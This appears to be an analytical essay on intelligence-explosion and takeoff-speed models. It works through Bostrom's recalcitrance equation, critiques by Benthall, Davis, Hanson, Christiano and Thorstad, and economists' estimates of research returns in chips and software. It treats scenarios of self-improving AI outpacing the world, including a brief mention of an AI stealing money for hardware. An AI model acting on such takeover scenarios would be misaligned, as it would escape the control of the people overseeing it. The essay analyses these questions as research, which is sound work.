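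Bostrom's caveat about physical limits on page 76 contains a slip in wording. He wrote that "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant" would cease to hold near those limits, but recalcitrance in the second case falls as 1/I. He presumably meant that it would stop falling.

A very high ceiling would hardly change the timing. Bostrom thought a speed-up of at least a million times over the human brain was physically possible (note 3, p. 270). In his second case, the system passes a millionfold gain about a minute before the end of month 18, so a limit at that height would affect only the last minute or so of the curve. Ord lists several ceilings that could be much lower, so an explosion could stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Even the best possible silicon chip or neural network might fall far short of what physics allows, and a system might lack training data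 for some skills.

Delays affect the curve much sooner. Bostrom's formula assumes that every improvement starts helping at once, but a project may have to train a new model or build new chips first. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". Suppose that in Bostrom's second case a better version takes over only every six months, and that the system improves at a fixed rate in between. By month 18, when the original formula reaches infinity, the system has improved only fourfold. It reaches about 220 times its starting level by month 36 and more than 11,000 times by month 42.

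That is still extremely fast, but this system never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that it can't as long as the generation time has a minimum, however large the gain in each round. Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that if the second generation of machines is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the waiting times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the speeds increase with the square of the generation number (1, 4, 9, 16), the sum stays below 1.65, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.

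So growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. A quantity might go 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 in successive years, with the number of zeros doubling each time. Every doubling takes less time than the one before, yet the quantity stays finite at every future date. Ord also gives the example of a system growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, it would never reach infinity either, though its start could be mistaken for that of a hyperbolic curve.

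Some loops in AI development can take only seconds, such as a model rewriting the software tools around it, but better training methods take months and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord doubts that the short loops could keep going for long if nothing else improved. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced slow human research, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could shrink no further, and finally level off. Bostrom's second case would then resemble only the period of acceleration.

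## 2014 to 2018: the first critics

Bostrom's growth curves all depend on how recalcitrance changes, and he had no measurements of it. Within months of the book's publication, critics asked whether anyone could measure it, and whether the case for a fast or moderate takeoff held up without measurements.

### No units for effort or difficulty

In October 2014, Sebastian Benthall, who later wrote *Don't Fear the Reaper*, searched the index of Bostrom's book for a definition of optimisation power. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, he concluded that Bostrom had explained the term only through recalcitrance and the rate of change, which were just as vague. He called this an "empty definition".

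Bostrom described optimisation power as quality-weighted design effort, but he gave no unit for it, and you need one to use the equation. Suppose a system improves by two steps in a year. An effort of 10 and a recalcitrance of 5 would give that result, and so would 100 and 50. If you work out recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress, as Bostrom suggested, and then put it back into the equation, you get the progress you started with. Katja Grace marked the equation "true by definition" in her summary of the chapter for the reading group.

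A definition can still be useful for prediction. Electrical resistance is defined as voltage divided by current, so the formula fits any single reading. It's useful because the resistance of a copper wire stays nearly the same when the voltage changes, so you can use one reading to predict the current at another voltage.

Recalcitrance might work like this too. If ten engineers make one improvement a year, recalcitrance is ten engineer-years per improvement, and the equation predicts that twenty engineers will make two. If they make only 1.4, either they got in each other's way or the work got harder, and you could try to find out which. But if you just recalculate recalcitrance as 14.3 to fit the result, no result can show that the equation is wrong, and you can't use it to make forecasts.

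Bostrom's defence is that he offered the equation as a qualitative scheme. One of Benthall's readers, who had earlier criticised Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, thought optimisation power was a good concept if nobody took it too literally, and a better one than "intelligence". In 2017 Benthall still found the model useful for spelling out intuitions about self-modifying machines.

MIRI defended the use of loosely defined quantities in general with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago. The merchant notices that writing lets people pass on good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones, so he predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He has no way to measure it, and historians would now distinguish several kinds of knowledge, but he'd still be closer to the truth than neighbours who expected nothing to change. However, he couldn't have said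 whether the change would take a century or five thousand years, and Bostrom's chapter addresses that kind of question, since it is about how long takeoff will last.

### Intelligence as several abilities

When MIRI answered Ernest Davis by saying that the single number for intelligence was a simplification, it gave the answer that Davis had expected. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, predicted that Bostrom would say this, and objected that the expectation of a quick takeoff depends on the simplification. (He had also covered himself on infinite intelligence. In a footnote, he explained that he meant a quantity limited only by the size of the universe and similar facts of cosmology.)

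Davis accepted that some things related to intelligence are easy to measure, such as processing speed, brain size and memory, but said nobody knew how to convert them into intelligence. Brains grew enormously before humans evolved, without giving any animal much power over the world. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

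He also agreed that Einstein and the village idiot are close together on a scale that includes mice, but he didn't think it followed that AI developers would cross the gap quickly. Minds like Einstein's are rare, so we know less about what makes them exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

Davis said that faster machines only save time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do anything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

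MIRI replied that saving time was what worried Bostrom. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. MIRI conceded that these scientists might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator. The writer Kevin Kelly had similarly argued that slower processes would soon hold back faster thinkers. MIRI also thought elephants were a poor guide, because evolution would have had difficulty producing the advantages Bostrom listed, such as electronic speed and software that its owner can copy or edit.

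MIRI addressed the point about a single number by citing a version of the argument by David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build still better programmers, then programming ability may explode, along with any reasoning abilities that go with it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, drew the same lesson from Chalmers, that intelligence can be a "grab-bag" of different abilities, provided that technology can keep improving some of the important ones.

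Another reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, applies Bostrom's equation to each ability separately. Each ability has its own recalcitrance, and optimisation power is something like money that a project can divide among programming, strategy or anything else. The writer agrees with Davis that Bostrom should have considered such models, but still expects a fast takeoff unless progress stalls in all the abilities that matter for design work.

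It may take only one roadblock. Suppose each round of research takes 100 hours, half of it programming and half of it waiting for experiments to run, and that the system gets better only at programming:

| Programming speed | Hours per round | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 50.05 | 2 times |

Research never goes more than twice as fast, however good the programming gets. The system can escape this limit if its programming lets it shorten experiments or skip some of them, but you can't tell whether it will from an equation with one number for intelligence. MIRI's own list of open questions included whether self-improvement would keep stalling and whether gains in an ability like programming would carry over to others. So the feedback argument still holds despite Davis's criticism, but he was right that the speed of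 the feedback depends on how the abilities depend on one another.

### Whether effort would grow enough

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and added that she didn't think it held. She had to fill in some assumptions that Bostrom doesn't state in the chapter, and two of the steps have no page reference. One is that recalcitrance won't rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. The other, which she thought the most controversial, is that either progress will be fast enough to be explosive even before the crossover, or the crossover will be close.

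A commenter in the group called the chapter's case for faster takeoffs "weak". The commenter thought that the hardware and content overhangs had probably been used up already, and that each could help only once anyway. Cheaper hardware, the commenter argued, helps every software project, so it gives no special reason to expect an explosion in AI. The remaining argument was that effort would grow. The commenter agreed that people would certainly work harder on a promising system, but said that projects attract more effort all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world. The commenter asked how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he thought the crossover was, since one of the two had to be unusual.

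Some members of the group tried to defend the overhangs. One suggested that an AI below human level might be unable to read, so it would still have a whole library to read once it learned how, but admitted that you would then have to explain why it learned so suddenly. Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for far more computers. That might make a big difference to a team of nine in a basement, but less to a government project that had already bought all the computers it could use.

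The content overhang now looks especially doubtful. Developers trained language models on much of the public web, so the models had absorbed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime well before they could do most human jobs.

The objection about effort depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system does the work of 10 engineers and gets outside help worth 1,000. Assume also that it would take 8.5 years to reach the crossover, which is how long it takes in Bostrom's second case if outside help alone would double the system every 18 months. Then the system attracts attention, and outside effort rises tenfold:

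| Recalcitrance | Time to crossover with 1,000 engineers' help | With 10,000 engineers' help |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.5 years | 8.6 years |
| Falls as 1/I | 8.5 years | 16 months |

If recalcitrance is constant, ten times as much help doesn't make the crossover happen any sooner, because the system improves about ten times as fast but has to improve ten times as much to reach it. This supports the commenter's doubt that interest in a project would help it to overtake everyone else.

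But even with constant recalcitrance, the extra help lets the system do the work of 1,000 engineers after about 14 months instead of 8.5 years. By then it still hasn't caught up with the outsiders, but it has become a hundred times better at design. A takeoff could therefore be quite fast without a crossover, if enough people joined in. Whether one project would end up dominating the world is a separate question.

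Grace also compared two imaginary projects, each a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and initially growing 10 per cent a year. One does all its own work, while the other gets most of its improvements from outside. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the formula for the self-reliant project reaches infinity in 10 years. The formula for the other takes 26 years, with the crossover in year 19.

The second project starts with eleven times as much effort behind it but improves no faster, so its work must be eleven times as hard. This explains the result, which seems backwards because help ought to speed a project up. You can't predict a takeoff from a project's current pace without knowing how much of the work comes from outside.

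### Recalcitrance that rises with intelligence

Benthall complained in 2014 that people who discussed optimisation power never mentioned computational complexity, the theory of how much computing different problems need. For some scheduling problems, the best known methods for finding the perfect schedule take about twice as many steps for each added job in the hardest cases, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more jobs in the same time. A good schedule is often much easier to find. Benthall also thought that people expected an explosion because they treated the optimiser as a black box.

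His 2017 paper has two arguments. In the first, Benthall let recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, just as effort does:

> dI/dt = (aI + b) ÷ (gI + h)

Here aI is the system's own effort and b is everyone else's. The work has a basic difficulty of h and gets harder by g for each unit of intelligence. When I is very large, b and h hardly matter, and the speed approaches a/g. Intelligence then grows linearly, so Benthall concluded that there would be no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

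He wrote that the speed approaches this limit from below, but that is true only if a/g is greater than b/h. In the next table, a and g are both 1, so the limit is 1 in both columns:

| Intelligence | Speed with b = 10 and h = 100 | Speed with b = 100 and h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The first system starts with few helpers and hard work, so it speeds up as it improves. The second has many helpers and easy work, and it slows down.

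Benthall was also wrong to say that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected it at some stage for several ways of raising intelligence, but didn't solve the equation for that case.

The larger problem is that Benthall's result is about what happens in the long run. Suppose h is a million and g is 1. While the system goes from 1 to 1,000, recalcitrance rises by only a tenth of one per cent, so if the system does most of the work itself, it grows almost exponentially the whole way. It would settle into linear growth only after it had become vastly more intelligent. Linear growth can also be fast if a/g is large. So a straight-line rise in difficulty prevents a fast takeoff only if it starts to matter early enough, and Benthall didn't estimate when it would. (The philosopher David Thorstad later used research records to argue that improvements get harder to find.)

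### Limits on better prediction

Benthall's second argument looks inside the black box. He argued that a system has to get better at prediction in order to improve itself, so if prediction is very hard to improve, there will be no explosion. He represented prediction by Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs:

> P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the prior, or how likely you thought a hypothesis was before you saw the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, P(D) is how likely the data were overall, and P(H|D) is how likely the hypothesis is now.

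Suppose one coin in a hundred has two heads. You pick a coin at random, toss it seven times and get seven heads. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has two heads is now 56 per cent. You could calculate this more accurately or more quickly, but thinking harder about those seven tosses won't tell you anything more about the coin. Three more heads would raise the chance to 91 per cent.

Benthall identified four things that a predictor could improve, and asked how far it could improve each by itself:

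| What the system improves | Limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | What the hardware allows | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite throughout |
| Data | None | Unknown |

The first two limits are real, but Benthall didn't say how far away they are. He noted that many programs only approximate Bayes' rule. A perfect calculation over every scientific hypothesis would be far beyond any computer, so a program might improve enormously and still be far from perfect. If a system reached superintelligence before it came near either limit, infinite recalcitrance at the limit wouldn't have slowed it much.

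The third row is largely a matter of definition. In Benthall's model, the prior is whatever the system believes without having learned it from data, so any well-founded change of belief counts as learning from data rather than as an improvement to the prior. But an engineer can make a program a better predictor by giving it better starting assumptions, based on years of experiments with other programs.

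That leaves data and hardware, which a system can't get just by rewriting itself. Benthall accepted this, and said the difficulty of obtaining them depends on the system's surroundings. But Bostrom's account also covers improvements that come from outside a system's own code. His examples include an AI that reads the Library of Congress and a project that buys thousands of extra computers. Limits on self-modification alone matter much less for a system with money, an internet connection and a large company working on it than for an isolated machine with no helpers.

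In his abstract, Benthall rejected the possibility that an AI could improve itself until it destroyed humanity, but in his conclusion he conceded that the argument wasn't decisive. He did identify data and hardware as good places to look for recalcitrance. If these become more expensive as a system grows, its progress will slow even if its algorithms keep getting better. He thought regulators who control data storage and computing hardware might therefore have more influence over the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

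### One project against the rest of the world

In 2014 Robin Hanson returned to his main objection from the 2008 debate. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he still couldn't see how one small project could overtake everybody else within weeks. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, and that if better software makes it easier to write better software, that should help people outside the project nearly as much as those inside it.

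Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's capability. To catch up, it has to double about ten more times than the world does. If the project doubles every month and the world every year, it catches up in 11 months. If the same feedback helps the world double every two months, the project needs 20 months. If the world also doubles every month, the project never catches up.

Hanson pointed out that a project that kept its discoveries secret would earn nothing from selling them. He also doubted that it would discover enough. He thought a much better mind, like a much better city, would need improvements to a great many specialised parts. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do vastly better than another. He thought it was silly to imagine one project inventing superintelligence, just as it would have been silly for somebody in the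 year 1000, who had heard that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, to imagine a blacksmith forging an industry.

Falling recalcitrance makes Hanson's question harder to answer. In Bostrom's second case, a system's percentage growth rate rises with its size. If the rest of the world grew as a single system under the same equation, the world would pull further ahead of a small project. The project can win only if the world's effort doesn't feed back on itself in the same way. That could well be true while people do most of the world's research, but it becomes less true once other projects have similar machines.

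*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* illustrates this disagreement with a company that owns a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. The writer thought the company would take over the world unless somebody leaked the potion or sold it to a rival. Hanson expected AI improvements to be sold, because software firms usually sell access to their improvements to pay for the next ones.

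Much later, a reader commented under Hanson's post that the biggest changes often come from reorganising what people already have. The shipping container was only a metal box, but it transformed world trade. This is a good reason to think progress can be sudden. But the container spread because other firms could copy it, so it doesn't help explain how one project could keep a lead over everyone else.

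### Weaker AI comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it's usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. An AI slightly weaker than an extremely powerful one would already change the world almost as much. When the extremely powerful one arrived, it would have to compete with economies and armies that were using the weaker kind.

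In Bostrom's terms, weaker AI would add to the outside effort to improve AI long before any system reached the human baseline. It would also find many of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for a human-level system. Getting from the human baseline to superintelligence might then take longer than Bostrom expected, even if research as a whole had sped up and human-level AI had arrived sooner.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. Hanson had put the doubling time in 2014 at fifteen years, or just under 5 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extraordinary. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according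 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano and Bostrom defined a "slow" takeoff differently. Bostrom measured how long one machine's capabilities took to rise, while Christiano measured how quickly the world economy grew. A takeoff that was slow by Christiano's definition could therefore easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

Christiano's argument is weakest for inventions that are useless until they are nearly finished. In his response to Bostrom, Hanson gave the example of emulating a human brain. An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so he could imagine a sudden gain when somebody got one to work. Bostrom's case of an AI that lacks a single key insight is similar.

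The history of other technologies is one guide to how likely such cases are. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it would replace. If a technology normally improves by 5 points a year and one invention adds 50, that is a ten-year jump. Large jumps are extremely rare, and AI Impacts hadn't found a convincing reason to expect one in AI more than elsewhere, although it considered the question open.

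This is evidence against a sudden leap, but a takeoff can be fast without one. In Bostrom's second case, the system improves a thousandfold in the 18 months after the crossover, and its ability rises smoothly throughout.

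## 2020 to 2026: recalcitrance estimated from research records

Economists who study innovation have an equation much like Bostrom's, but theirs has units. They measure effort by the number of researchers and results by percentage growth per year, using records from industries such as chip-making and farming. These records show how the difficulty of research changed as a technology improved, though none of them covers a machine that improves itself.

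### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

> Growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. If ten researchers improve a product by 20 per cent in a year, research productivity is 2 per cent per researcher. In Bostrom's terms, the number of researchers is the optimisation power, and research productivity is the inverse of recalcitrance if you count gains in percentages.

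To find the effective number of researchers, the economists divided research spending by the average pay of graduates. A researcher who earns twice the average counts as two people, which is a rough version of Bostrom's weighting for quality. (It works only if firms pay people roughly what their work is worth. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to using market prices to add up resources.)

Their best-known case is Moore's law in its original form, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They found that between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose eighteenfold, while chips went on improving by about 35 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell eighteenfold,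 halving about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research you count. If you count each firm's spending only in proportion to its share of patents in semiconductors, the fall is eightfold. A broader count gives a 26-fold fall. Intel's figures alone give a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

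Research productivity also fell in most other fields. Across the US economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the early twenty-first century. But productivity rose by one measure of cotton research, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before becoming less productive. Bostrom had expected some problems to get easier before they got harder.

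### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) used this evidence to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He compared research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

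Thorstad accepted that AI might be better at holding large amounts of knowledge, but he argued that the best ideas would still run out if machines replaced human researchers, because the cause is the problem itself. Even a slight fall in research productivity would become a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

He also warned against assuming that a fast trend will continue. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

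Thorstad then considered Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He found three plausible but too weak to support an explosion: easy improvements to the first brain emulation, reading a library, and buying more hardware. He argued that the Library of Congress is already part of what humanity knows, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". (But no single person has read it all, so a system that had would be in a different position from humanity.) He thought two other reasons, the missing key insight and the switch to a better subsystem, restated the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

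Thorstad's most important objection is to the 1/I curve, which Bostrom had inferred from an 18-month doubling time under constant effort. Thorstad replied that effort in the chip industry had risen, as Bostrom conceded in note 23, and that better hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

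He concluded that hardware had become harder to improve, and that intelligence must have become even harder to improve, since it rises more slowly than hardware. On those assumptions, Bostrom's model wouldn't give even exponential growth.

### Transistors or doublings

The first half of that conclusion does not fully follow, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of gain, while the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971.

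You can work out recalcitrance per transistor from the same record:

1. At one doubling every two years, 43 years bring 21.5 doublings. The number of transistors on a chip therefore rose about 3 million times.
2. Growth stayed at 35 per cent a year, so by 2014 chips were also gaining transistors about 3 million times as fast as in 1971.
3. Effort had risen 18 times. Dividing effort by speed shows that recalcitrance had fallen to 18 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 1/165,000 of its starting level.
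4. Eighteen is about 3 million to the power of 0.2. Recalcitrance therefore fell roughly as I^(0.2 − 1), which is I^(−0.8).

This is close to Bostrom's 1/I. Suppose a system does all its own design work, and the amount it does rises in proportion to its transistors. Starting at a pace of one doubling a year, it would improve a thousandfold in 1.8 years, compared with 1.4 years under the 1/I curve and 10 years under constant recalcitrance. The choice of firms hardly affects the estimate. Even with the largest fall in research productivity in the working paper, 352-fold, recalcitrance per transistor fell as I^(−0.6).

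If you count progress in doublings instead, chips gained half a doubling a year throughout, but each doubling took eighteen times as much effort by the end as at the start. Recalcitrance therefore rose eighteenfold, or about 14 per cent with each doubling.

Other scales give results in between:

| Measure of intelligence | Change from 1971 to 2014 | Change in recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3 million times | Fell to 1/165,000 |
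| Square root of transistors | 1,700 times | Fell to about 1/100 |
| Fifth root of transistors | 20 times | Hardly changed |
| Number of doublings | 21.5 added | Rose 18 times |

Every row describes the same chips and researchers, so we can't tell from Moore's law whether recalcitrance rises or falls without first choosing a scale for intelligence.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the economists' work, similarly questioned why exponential growth should be treated as normal. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and its writer found it odd that anyone would be surprised if the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. Bloom and colleagues had already called their unit of progress "clearly just a convenient definition" and suggested that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to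 achieve?"

The definition is sensible for economists, who want to know whether a fixed number of researchers can keep living standards growing at a steady percentage. But the natural scale for an AI that does its own research is how much design work it can do. The dispute is then about how much extra design work you get from extra transistors.

Thorstad cites as evidence a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. If design ability follows the same pattern, the last row of the table applies.

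But a linear score can hide exponential progress, as Ord pointed out about chess ratings. Thorstad also invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had. METR's task lengths have been doubling every few months and are now a reasonable candidate, although they measure success at particular tasks.

Once an AI can do a researcher's job, more chips can also run more copies of it, whether or not its test score improves. Twice as many copies might do less than twice the work because of poor coordination, but on the figures for Moore's law, the feedback could still speed up. Design work would only have to grow slightly faster than the fifth root of the number of transistors, so 32 times as many transistors would need to yield just over twice as much design work.

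The record from 1971 to 2014 can't show whether they would, because no chip in those years could run an AI that did a researcher's job. It also doesn't show how much longer chips can improve. Thorstad noted that the smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms wide.

### The standard research equation

The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of Moore's law, had proposed a more general equation in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used it to compare progress in several kinds of software. With slightly different letters, it is

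> dA/dt = k S^a A^(1 − b)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the research input and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how well research can be divided among researchers. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If a is ½, doubling the number makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

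The exponent b is how quickly percentage growth gets harder as the technology improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes this easier to see:

> Growth rate = k S^a ÷ A^b

If b is zero, the same researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever, but if b is 1, the percentage growth they produce halves each time the technology doubles.

In Bostrom's terms, S^a is the optimisation power, after allowing for duplicated work. Everything else belongs to recalcitrance, which is A^(b − 1) ÷ k. If intelligence is measured on the same scale as A, his cases and the economists' estimates fit on one list:

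| b | Recalcitrance | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls as 1/A | Bostrom's second case |
| 0.2 | Falls as A^(−0.8) | Moore's law |
| 1 | Stays constant | Bostrom's first case |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to A | Benthall's model, in the long run |
| 3.1 | Rises as A^2.1 | Productivity of the US economy |

The figures for Moore's law and the US economy assume that a is 1. Chips have the lowest b of any case in the working paper except one of the two measures of cotton research. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast that it used up the easier ideas sooner, not because ideas ran out unusually quickly for each doubling.

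The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For Moore's law, r is about 5. For the US economy it is about 0.3, so research input has to double about three times to double productivity once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and A is the amount of thinking you can get from a fixed stock of chips. The research input is then proportional to A. Putting S = cA into the equation for the growth rate gives

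> Growth rate = k c^a A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the AI improves, so growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Falling recalcitrance is therefore not enough for an explosion if researchers get in each other's way. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, recalcitrance falls as A^(−0.3), but twice as many AI researchers supply only 1.4 times the effective effort, and progress slows. Bostrom's solved cases leave this out because they treat the system's effort as equal to its intelligence.

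Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which AIs write research papers. At first, one AI writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
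| AIs at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With threefold increases, r is 0.63 and progress slows. With increases of half, r is 1.7, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

The main weakness in Thorstad's use of the fishing example is that ideas get harder to find in both cases. He was right that falling research productivity compounds over many rounds, but growth in the number of researchers compounds too, and the outcome depends on whether that number grows faster than productivity falls.

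### Chess, the best record

Erdil and colleagues worked with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They focused on software because an AI could improve it without waiting for new chips. They measured progress mainly by how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance.

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains, and a gain of about 99 points is worth as much as doubling the computer's speed. The researchers used 255 of these estimates from 2013 to 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

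They estimated a at 0.39 and b at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If chess programs did their own research with these returns, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. A thousandfold improvement would take about 13 times as long as the first doubling, compared with ten times under exponential growth. So when r is a little below 1, the formula rules out an explosion but still allows a very large and fairly quick gain.

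Recalcitrance also fell in this case, roughly as A^(−0.5). Returns were below 1 because doubling the number of tests raised the pace by only about 31 per cent.

A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research input. For Stockfish, this gives 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut is exact only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth.

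Even the careful estimate has problems. Developers may run more tests when the work is going well, so progress may drive research as well as result from it. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The statistical model allows for such jumps, but one in eleven years is weak evidence of how often to expect them.

### Four other kinds of software

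For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They counted the people who had published on each subject and used Bayes' rule to update a broad initial guess, in which r had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
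| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

(Reinforcement learning trains programs by reward, and its figure is for how little practice they need. The logic puzzles ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of conditions. Linear programming is a method for problems such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of orders.)

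All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic-puzzle solvers excludes values below 1, and the doubling time for those solvers rests on the least direct evidence. Erdil and colleagues gave the algorithms the two-year doubling time of Moore's law because an earlier study had found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Counting authors is also risky because r depends on which authors are included. Dividing growth rates for computer vision gives an r of about 1.45, so the number of authors in the data must have grown by more than 60 per cent a year. A broader count that grew half as fast would double r. Erdil and colleagues wrote that the choice of count matters most in new fields, where a narrow count starts from a small base and grows quickly. They had too little data to tell which count was right.

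They found a deeper problem when they reanalysed the figures for the US economy. Research and productivity had risen together so closely that, for estimating a and b separately, 66 yearly observations were about as informative as three independent ones. The data couldn't rule out an a of zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on productivity.

If a technology improved by 35 per cent a year regardless of how many people worked on it, dividing that rate by any growing number would show falling productivity. This matters for every claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It would be strange if research had no effect on chips, but we think so because we know how engineers make them. The two growth rates don't show it.

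Other models have nevertheless used the estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a value of 1.25 for the returns to software research from Epoch's work, though it allows for wide uncertainty in the underlying exponents. That value is based on evidence from a chess program and four thinly documented fields, and it depends on several choices about whom to count.

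### Training, running and scale

An AI that needs less computing to run can do more research on the same chips. The formula for AI-run research needs figures for this kind of progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain account of the same estimates, points out that the figures for computer vision instead measure the computing needed to *train* a system. The figures for reinforcement learning measure the amount of experience needed. Neither set directly measures how many AI researchers a data centre could run.

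Forethought, a research organisation, argued that the difference matters less than it seems, because a developer who can train a system with less computation can use the same chips to train a larger and more capable one. For large language models, Forethought cited an estimate that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of equal quality had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running models. For a given growth in research input, a doubling time of four months instead of eight would double the simple estimate of r.

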